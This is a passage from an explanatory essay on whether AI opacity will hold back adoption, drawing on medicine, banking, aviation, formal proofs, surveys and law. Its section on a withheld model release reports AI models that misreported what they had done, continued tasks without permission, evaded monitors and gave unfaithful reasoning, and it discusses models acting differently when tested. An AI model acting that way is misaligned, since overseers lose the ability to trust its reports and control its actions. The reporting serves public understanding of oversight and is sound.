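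London's argument is therefore strongest where a trial can test the decision that doctors will make. It is weaker for programs that choose between treatments, because no accuracy test can settle how a patient should weigh a longer life against worse side effects. Similarly, a recent review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

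### What American law asks of clinical software

American law lets opaque software into clinics but usually makes it go through more review. A law of December 2016 exempted some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices, as the FDA explains. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

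- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

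Only the last condition directly concerns opacity. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. This applies "regardless of the complexity of the software" and whether or not the method is proprietary. The FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unusual patient data.

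This is less demanding than it may sound, because the recommended description can give machine learning as the general method, and much of it concerns data and test results. The FDA also says it will help clinicians to understand how the logic applied to a particular patient. But the guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways, so it is unclear how much they would have to explain about a neural network's individual outputs.

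Urgency matters as well, because a hurried doctor cannot review anything properly and is more likely to trust the computer too much. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the same program would count as a device if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), complained that an earlier January version left unclear which decisions are "time critical".

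Software that fails any of these conditions can still reach patients if it meets the rules for devices. For riskier products, the FDA first reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it detected 87 percent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. A specialist can check a doubtful result by examining the eye, and the company accepted liability for the system's diagnoses. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

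### Why banks trusted neural networks with fraud

Card issuers adopted neural networks in the 1990s, while American lenders were still reluctant to use them to decide who got credit. HNC Software introduced the Falcon network in 1992 to spot suspicious card payments. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported soon afterwards that HNC had also agreed to build Visa a system to detect dishonest merchants. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*.

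Neural networks were much better at detecting fraud than the hand-written rules they replaced. In an early test, researchers trained a network on an issuer's past transactions and then ran it on all account activity from the following two months. It caught roughly ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the issuer's rules, with one-twentieth as many false alarms. In credit scoring, by contrast, neural networks offered at most a small improvement over a good scorecard.

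Issuers also found out quickly whether the network was right, because customers report payments they did not make. If it blocked a genuine payment, a phone call could usually fix the mistake. If it missed a fraud, the issuer usually paid, since American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Issuers had chosen the opaque system and bore most of the cost of its failures, so they had good reason to test it.

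Under Regulation B, refusing to authorise a payment at the till does not generally count as refusing credit, so the bank does not have to give the customer reasons. But the bank's fraud analysts wanted reasons to help them decide what to investigate. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, a vendor's account, describes a feature called Reason Reporter that supplied them alongside the scores. These reasons were for staff to use, and nobody had a legal right to challenge them.

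### Why the Basel Committee withdrew banks' own models

Regulators also allowed banks to use complicated models to decide how much capital they needed, and later withdrew that permission. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, published rules that included the Advanced Measurement Approach. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could use its own model to estimate operational risk, the risk of losses from, for example, fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. The bank then had to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand.

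In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed to end the use of internal models to set capital requirements for operational risk. The Committee said that the approach's "inherent complexity", and a wide range of modelling practices that made banks hard to compare, had made capital requirements more variable and reduced confidence in them. According to the Committee's press release, the new method would replace both the internal models and the three simpler approaches then in use. The Committee adopted a final version in December 2017, and it was due to take effect in 2023.

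The replacement is a public formula that starts from the size of a bank's business, measured by a business indicator that roughly reflects its income. If the indicator is €2 billion, the basic requirement is 12 percent of the first billion and 15 percent of the second, or €270 million. The formula then compares this amount with 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over ten years. If those losses average €18 million, the two amounts are equal and the requirement stays at €270 million. If they average €36 million, the requirement rises to about €335 million. An outsider with the bank's figures can repeat the whole calculation.

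Opacity was part of the reason for the change, but the models were also hard to test. Nobody can check an estimate of the worst year in a thousand against ten or twenty years of records. Banks also saved money when their models produced low numbers, so supervisors could not just rely on the banks' own estimates. Even if every supervisor had understood every model, similar banks might still have reached very different answers.

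The Committee's treatment of other models supports this explanation. It let banks keep their own models for many kinds of loan, where defaults are common enough to test predictions, but barred the most advanced models for loans to large companies and other banks, which rarely default. Complexity alone would have given the Committee little reason to treat these loans differently. The Committee also set a minimum for the total capital requirement, which limited how much internal models could reduce it.

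### How far aircraft may use neural networks

Aviation regulators were still writing their rules for neural networks at the start of 2026. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, expects developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test that the code meets it. An engineer can do this for an instruction that limits how far a rudder moves, but not for a single weight in a neural network, because the weights produce their effect together and none has a separate function. Kroll's example of complex but trustworthy aviation software therefore does not automatically extend to learned systems.

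In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration favoured an incremental approach and distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The first kind is easier to certify because engineers can test the same network that will fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first detailed proposal in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covered systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left more autonomous ones for later. A manufacturer that wanted to use a network sooner had to agree with the regulator on how to show that each product was safe.

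Engineers may be able to guarantee some of a network's behaviour without understanding all of it. Researchers developing a collision-avoidance system for drones replaced a table of advice of more than two gigabytes with small neural networks that took up less than three megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University wrote a program that could prove statements about these networks for every input in a given range. For example, it could prove that a network would never advise a turn in a certain direction when another aircraft was in a given position. The program proved most of the ten properties they tried and found counterexamples to two. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than testing a million flights, but it covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

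### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have a better way to check opaque work, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how its author found it. For example, it takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work, even if a machine found them by a method nobody can follow.

A proof checker such as Lean does this for whole proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step in a formal language, and a small core program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Readers have to trust the core program instead of the author, and they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone has defined a term wrongly, Lean may verify a valid proof of a different theorem.

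Before such checkers were practical, long computer-assisted proofs could remain in doubt for years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that relied on huge computer calculations. After several years, the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014.

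AI made this kind of checking much more important in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Human experts could not quickly referee so many papers, but the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported that about 45 percent came with code that a proof checker could test.

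OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that on 18 October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and had a Lean version of the proof the next day. Mathematicians could accept the result before they understood the argument, and without knowing how the model found it.

Mathematicians still want to understand computer-checked proofs, because a good argument often helps with other problems. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. Experts worked through the proof even though the proof checker Lean had certified it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). They could learn from the proof even though the model that produced it was opaque. A doctor cannot study a risk score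 in the same way if the neural network supplies only a number.

### The terms that recur

Five conditions recur in these cases, though no technology met all of them perfectly.

| Technology | Tested against outcomes | Individual results checkable | Errors reversible | Someone bears the cost of errors | People affected have a right to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Yes, in trials | Partly | Often | Maker and doctor, if at fault | To risks, not mechanism |
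| IDx-DR | Yes, in a trial | Yes, by a specialist | Often, if noticed | The company | Not to the network's workings |
| Fraud networks | Yes, continually | Yes, by asking the customer | Usually | Mainly the bank | Generally no |
| AI-written proofs in Lean | Not needed | Yes, completely | Yes | The author's reputation | No |
| Banks' operational risk models | Hardly possible | No | Not after a bank fails | The bank, and sometimes the public | Supervisors could demand them |

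The first two conditions seem to matter most, and one can sometimes replace the other. A proof in Lean needs no record of past accuracy because anyone can check it, while lithium needed a trial because one patient's recovery is weak evidence that it works. Banks' operational risk models had neither checkable results nor a record of accuracy, and they are the only technology in the table whose permission was withdrawn. Weaker evidence is more acceptable when errors can be reversed. A bank can try out a fraud network on real customers because a blocked card is a nuisance, but an airline cannot wait for collisions to reveal mistakes.

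Liability helps mainly by giving someone a reason to test the system. It would have given banks little reason to test their operational risk models, because a bank that fails for lack of capital may be unable to pay for its mistake. When people have no legal right to reasons for a decision, an opaque system faces one less legal obstacle, but this does not show that those people are satisfied. A customer whose card stops working abroad may well want an explanation.

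Some technologies have been accepted without meeting all of these conditions. Brazil kept its paperless voting machines although voters could not check their own votes, and Wisconsin kept COMPAS although nobody had validated it there. The table is also a small selection, and there is probably a technology that met most of the conditions and still failed. The most awkward exception is patent medicines, which Americans bought for more than a century without good trials, reliable ways to check a cure or much hope of compensation. The conditions therefore describe what doctors, regulators and firms with money at stake have tended to want, and are a poor guide to what individual customers will buy.

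## Will opacity hold back the adoption of AI?

Some people expect opacity to keep AI out of work where mistakes have serious consequences or the law requires reasons for decisions. Others expect people to accept whatever performs well, as surgeons accepted ether. A more cynical forecast is that institutions will keep demanding explanations but settle for ones that satisfy a rule without describing how the model reached its answer. AI has so many uses that each forecast could be right for some of them.

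### Amodei's legal and safety barriers

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity was already keeping AI out of valuable work. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can say in detail why a generative model, such as the one behind a chatbot, gives a particular answer, because training rather than a programmer sets its billions of internal numbers.
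2. Developers therefore cannot set firm limits on what the model might do.
3. In high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, a few mistakes could be very harmful. In some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, the law also requires an explanation.
4. Companies therefore do not use the models for such work.

Researchers have begun to reduce the ignorance that this argument starts from. In one mid-sized model, Anthropic found more than 30 million combinations of internal units that correspond to recognisable concepts. It can also trace some of the steps between concepts. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a concept for Texas and then one for Austin. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and he expected that researchers would need another five to ten years to diagnose a model's problems reliably.

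The argument that people cannot limit a model they do not understand is weaker. Suppose a company lets a model prepare payments to suppliers, but its payment system rejects anything over £500 and a clerk must approve the rest. The company knows it can lose at most £500 on one payment, even if it does not know how the model works. Such outside limits work less well when the harm comes from what the model tells somebody, as with medical advice.

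The legal barrier is fairly narrow. American lenders can meet their duty to give reasons with a constrained neural network like Equifax's, but they can hardly do so with a large language model, so the duty probably keeps language models from making lending decisions. It does not stop lenders from using them to read payslips or answer customers' questions. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic planned to use its research to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

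### Slow adoption where errors are costly

*AI as normal technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar prediction based on different evidence. It draws on their list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what people will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and make decisions about them accordingly. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods and a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods were rare, and none used transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

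Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI adoption is slow. The less intelligible a model is, the harder it is for testers to foresee everything that could go wrong once people rely on it, and regulators often enforce the resulting caution. They therefore expect adoption to stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

Their main example is Epic's sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of the cases at one hospital. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The model looked accurate in Epic's tests partly because the records contained this information. On the ward, the information was missing until a doctor already suspected sepsis, and by then a warning was of little use.

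In this example, the opacity came more from secrecy than from complexity. The Michigan researchers who exposed the failure described the model as a kind of logistic regression, which is one of the easier methods to interpret. Epic did not publish the list of factors, but a doctor who had seen it might well have questioned the inclusion of antibiotics. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model despite its opacity.

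Organisations may also choose simple models for reasons unrelated to safety. Simple models are cheap, and they often predict human behaviour about as accurately as complex ones. In Florida, for example, a three-line rule predicted rearrests about as well as a complex model. The list of 50 uses is good evidence that complex models had not replaced simple ones in such decisions by 2025, but weaker evidence that opacity was the reason.

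### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, that asked 118 firms what holds back their use of AI. Transparency and explainability were a large constraint for 16 percent of firms and a medium one for 38 percent. A shortage of skilled staff was a large constraint for 25 percent and a medium one for 32 percent. Counting both levels, opacity therefore constrained about as many firms as the staff shortage did.

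Even so, three-quarters of the firms were already using AI. Among firms that used it or planned to, only 34 percent said they completely understood the AI technologies they had, while 46 percent said they partly did. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, a hard-to-interpret type that includes XGBoost, which made up 32 percent of all uses. These findings differ from the list of 50 uses, though many of the banks' uses were in areas like internal operations, where nobody is refused anything.

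The regulators published a larger survey, of 196 firms, in October 2026. The share using AI had reached 86 percent, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), although the regulators warned that the two surveys covered different firms. Generative AI made up 56 percent of the systems that firms reported.

Firms said they understood the systems they built much better than those they bought. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 77 percent claimed deep knowledge of systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24 percent for systems they had bought. For bought systems, 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

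Firms relied on outside suppliers more for their most important systems than for others, even though systems built in-house would presumably be easier to examine. Suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those with the greatest effect on the business or its customers, compared with 39 percent of all systems. Two years earlier, they provided 35 percent of the highly material ones. Firms did mind the opacity, since 34 percent called limited transparency a major constraint on using outside AI, while 40 percent named security and resilience. These worries may have slowed the growth but did not prevent it, perhaps because few banks could build a comparable language model themselves.

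The evidence for Amodei's argument is stronger for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. DIGIT reports that 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had deployed any with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent were using agents, or expected to within the next year, for sensitive tasks such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

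It is less clear that opacity is the reason. The survey had no question about whether firms would give an agent more freedom if they could follow its workings, and 57 percent of respondents rated the risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe. If an agent made just as many mistakes but somebody could read every step of its reasoning afterwards, most banks would probably still want a person to approve a large payment beforehand.

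### Do people prefer accuracy to explanations?

The view that people will tolerate opacity rests on two assumptions: that they care more about getting the right result than about how a system produced it, and that AI will give them better results than the alternatives. Psychologists have tested the first assumption by asking people to choose between accuracy and explanation.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the earlier studies, participants read about uses of AI and rated how important it was that somebody could explain the system's decisions in non-technical terms, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising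 photographs. The average across all uses was 3.70 in a sample chosen to resemble the American population and 3.68 in one chosen to resemble the British population.

The researchers then varied the stakes of the AI's decision and the scarcity of what it was handing out. In one scenario, an AI decided who would get a vaccine. The 84 participants in this study wanted an explanation more when the stakes were high, and also when what the AI was handing out was scarce.

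In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, both in a group of 112 and in a representative American sample of 1,344. They leaned further towards it when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which people had most wanted explanations.

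The result is less decisive than it sounds. In both studies, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so the preference was small compared with how much answers varied. The effects of stakes and scarcity were also extremely small in the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of the two. The slider favoured accuracy, because an explanation is of little use if the system is never right. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tilted answers further towards accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

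Real choices are usually closer. Suppose one diagnostic program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and explains nothing, while another makes 100 and explains each result. If doctors can use the explanations to catch more than 50 of the second program's mistakes, patients are better off with it, and choosing it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. The studies did not offer anyone this kind of choice.

People who had more time to think gave more varied answers. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors voted on three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in four scenarios. They preferred accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios, but valued explanations at least as much in the other two, which were about recruitment and criminal justice. Some jurors pointed out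 that an explanation gives people a chance to learn and improve their prospects.

Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but their distinction makes sense. A rejected job applicant can use a reason to do better next time, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment. So the stakes alone don't determine what people want. The juries' views also fit Chesterman's suggestion that opacity matters most where an institution owes people reasons.

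Even in medicine, accuracy does not always come first. In 2021 Thomas Ploug and colleagues published a survey in which 1,027 Danish adults chose between imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six ways. Whether a doctor had final responsibility influenced their choices most, with 47 percent of the total weight, followed by explainability at 27 percent. Accuracy was not among the top three. These weights depend on how much the options differed in each respect, so accuracy might have counted for more if the gap had been larger.

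These studies measured opinions about hypothetical systems. In practice, many people tolerate opacity. OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October 2026 that more than a billion people a month were using Google's Gemini app, according to PPC Land. Almost none of these users can know how the models produce their answers, and even the companies can't know in any detail. But people's willingness to plan a holiday with a chatbot is weak evidence that they would accept its decision on a benefit claim.

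### A release decided by tests of behaviour

OpenAI's decision to withhold a model shows how a leading developer judges a system it cannot fully explain. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October and could do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

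The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and that it more often continued a task without asking the user's permission. Both findings are about behaviour, and nobody at OpenAI is reported to have objected that the model was harder to understand.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is a clearer example. OpenAI released it even though it was harder to monitor, while holding back a model that behaved worse. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, it was more likely than an earlier model to respect safety restrictions, but its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, had become less useful for monitoring it. When testers tried to provoke it, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

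In addition to using test results, OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of models like Astra during internal use. Staff may use a model only after it passes an evaluation of its alignment, or how well it does what people want. But people can read a model's reasoning without knowing how it computes its answers.

Judging a model by its behaviour has a weakness if the model may be deceiving its testers. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is unreliable. The tests are still useful, since they did detect deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that passes may be honest, or it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Doctors did not face this problem with lithium. The closest historical parallel is voting software that cheats only in real elections. The German judges would not accept official testing as a substitute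 for a count that voters could check.

### Explanations that only satisfy the form

The prediction that institutions will settle for superficial explanations also has some logic. Laws require organisations to give reasons, and customers ask for them. A plausible-sounding reason is cheap to produce, while one that faithfully describes a complex model is expensive and may be impossible. Recipients usually cannot tell the two apart, so organisations have little incentive to pay for the faithful one.

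British firms use explanation tools widely. In the 2024 survey, 81 percent of those using AI had at least one explanation method, and more than half had three or more. The most common, at 72 percent, was feature importance, which ranks the factors that matter most to a model overall. It can show that income matters more than age across all customers, but not why the model turned down a particular customer. The second most common, at 64 percent, was SHAP, which explains individual scores, though imperfectly.

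The 34 percent figure for complete understanding shows that having the tools did not mean understanding the models. 94 percent of firms that answered the full 2026 survey had policies or principles for AI, but DIGIT reports that only about half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. These findings are consistent with the cynical prediction but do not prove it, because engineers also use explanation tools to find faults, and a firm may write its policy first and organise the monitoring later.

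Language models make superficial explanations much easier to produce, because a user can ask for one. When MYCIN's users typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was using. When a chatbot is asked why, it generates new text, which may have little to do with how it produced its first answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined how one of their models added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

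Another Anthropic team, led by Yanda Chen, tested models that write out their reasoning. They added a hint about the answer to a question and looked for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, but the later finding that GPT-6 Astra had become better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning suggests that the problem persists.

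Institutions can test the explanations that AI systems give for their decisions. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the stated reason is high card balances. An inspector can submit the same application with lower balances. If neither the decision nor the underlying score changes, the stated reason was probably false. This test takes a few seconds per case, but it requires access to the model, which customers do not have. Superficial explanations are therefore most likely to persist where no regulator, court or rival has both the access and a reason to check.

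### Laws moving in both directions

Legal duties to explain AI decisions are growing in some places and shrinking in others. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on benefits. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. People harmed by a significant decision based on such a system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision.

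The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. It proposed that the rules for uses such as credit and hiring take effect by December 2027 at the latest, and both the European Parliament and the member states backed that date in 2026. Meanwhile, the court rulings that helped push SCHUFA towards a readable score had made the EU's older data protection law stricter in practice.

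Britain loosened the same data protection law after leaving the EU. The law had generally prohibited significant decisions made entirely by computer, except with consent, under a contract or where another law allowed them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most of them, under provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations must still tell people about such a decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide a human review if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In the United States, lenders still have to give reasons for their decisions, but the CFPB has withdrawn its warning that complexity does not excuse them from doing so.

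These laws require an explanation but don't ban models for being opaque. Their effect on adoption depends largely on what courts and regulators accept as an explanation. If they accept a list of factors that nobody has checked against the model, the requirement will hardly slow adoption, but if they insist on accuracy, it will keep some models out of lending, hiring and benefits. Even Amodei, who considers it unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how powerful AI works, did not want governments to require inspections of models' inner workings yet, because nobody knew what such a law should specify. His essay instead recommends making companies disclose their safety practices.

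### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that regulators may be holding algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. A judge explains a sentence by citing the seriousness of the offence or the defendant's record. Nobody asks what happened in the judge's brain, and psychologists have found that people often don't know what influenced their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that an algorithm should likewise justify its decisions with ordinary practical reasons, and that explanations of its internal structure are usually irrelevant.

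Human decisions can be opaque too, and American judges and parole boards long didn't have to explain theirs. So anyone who rejects an algorithm for being opaque should ask how much better the person replacing it could explain their own decisions.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a stricter standard for algorithms is justified in some situations, such as automated transport. One reason is that we can usually guess where other people will go wrong, because we make similar mistakes. We can guess that a driver may miss a stop sign in fog, for example, but a self-driving car might miss one in bright sunshine because of a few stickers. Hearing that the car "believed" there was no sign would not help an engineer much. To predict which other signs it might miss, the engineer would need to know how the system processes images.

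A judge who gives a reason can be questioned about it on appeal, and will look inconsistent if they contradict it in the next case. A language model's stated reason does not bind it in the same way. Mistakes also spread further when many organisations use the same system, as they did when Horizon produced false shortfalls in branches across Britain. This wider spread is a reason to test algorithms more thoroughly than individual people, but not necessarily to require more explanation.

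It is not clear whether the public wants more explanation from AI than from humans. Nussberger and colleagues asked only about AI, and they recommend comparing their results with what people expect from human decision makers. If people want just as much explanation from a doctor or a judge, opacity would be less of a special obstacle to AI.

### Where history is a weak guide

Most of the technologies in the historical cases did one job, so people could test how well they did it. A bank that bought a neural network to detect fraud knew exactly what it would use the network for. A general-purpose model may translate a letter and then check a contract, and its developers cannot list in advance everything people will ask of it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an early Microsoft chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected users to exchange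 more than a few messages with it. Regulators can still approve a model for one use, as they do with drugs, but most people will use it without asking a regulator.

People who refused an opaque technology have also usually given up little by doing so. Logistic regression predicted pneumonia deaths nearly as well as the neural network did, and German banks seem to have lost little when SCHUFA simplified its score. But no readable program can write software or prove theorems as well as the best AI models of 2026. People who insist on readable systems for this kind of work would have to give up most of the benefit, so resistance is probably less likely than history suggests. The old cases remain a better guide to how people will treat opaque models that predict who will repay a loan or commit another crime, because simple models still do well at those tasks.

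AI models also change faster than institutions can act to restrict them. Spanish courts took seven years to order the release of BOSCO's code. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). If a court took seven years to rule on a language model, the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

Most of the restrictions began when someone had a decision to contest, such as a teacher given a low score or a borrower refused a loan. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has chosen to use it and can ignore its advice. No one has refused them anything, so they have no decision to appeal and no legal claim to reasons. The closest historical parallel is patent medicines, which people kept buying for decades without knowing what was in them.

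The line between private and official use is not always clear, however. A council employee might paste an application for a disabled parking permit into a chatbot, ask whether it meets the rules, and then write the refusal in their own words. The applicant would have as much reason to object as the woman the city's program turned down, but might never find out that the employee had used a chatbot.
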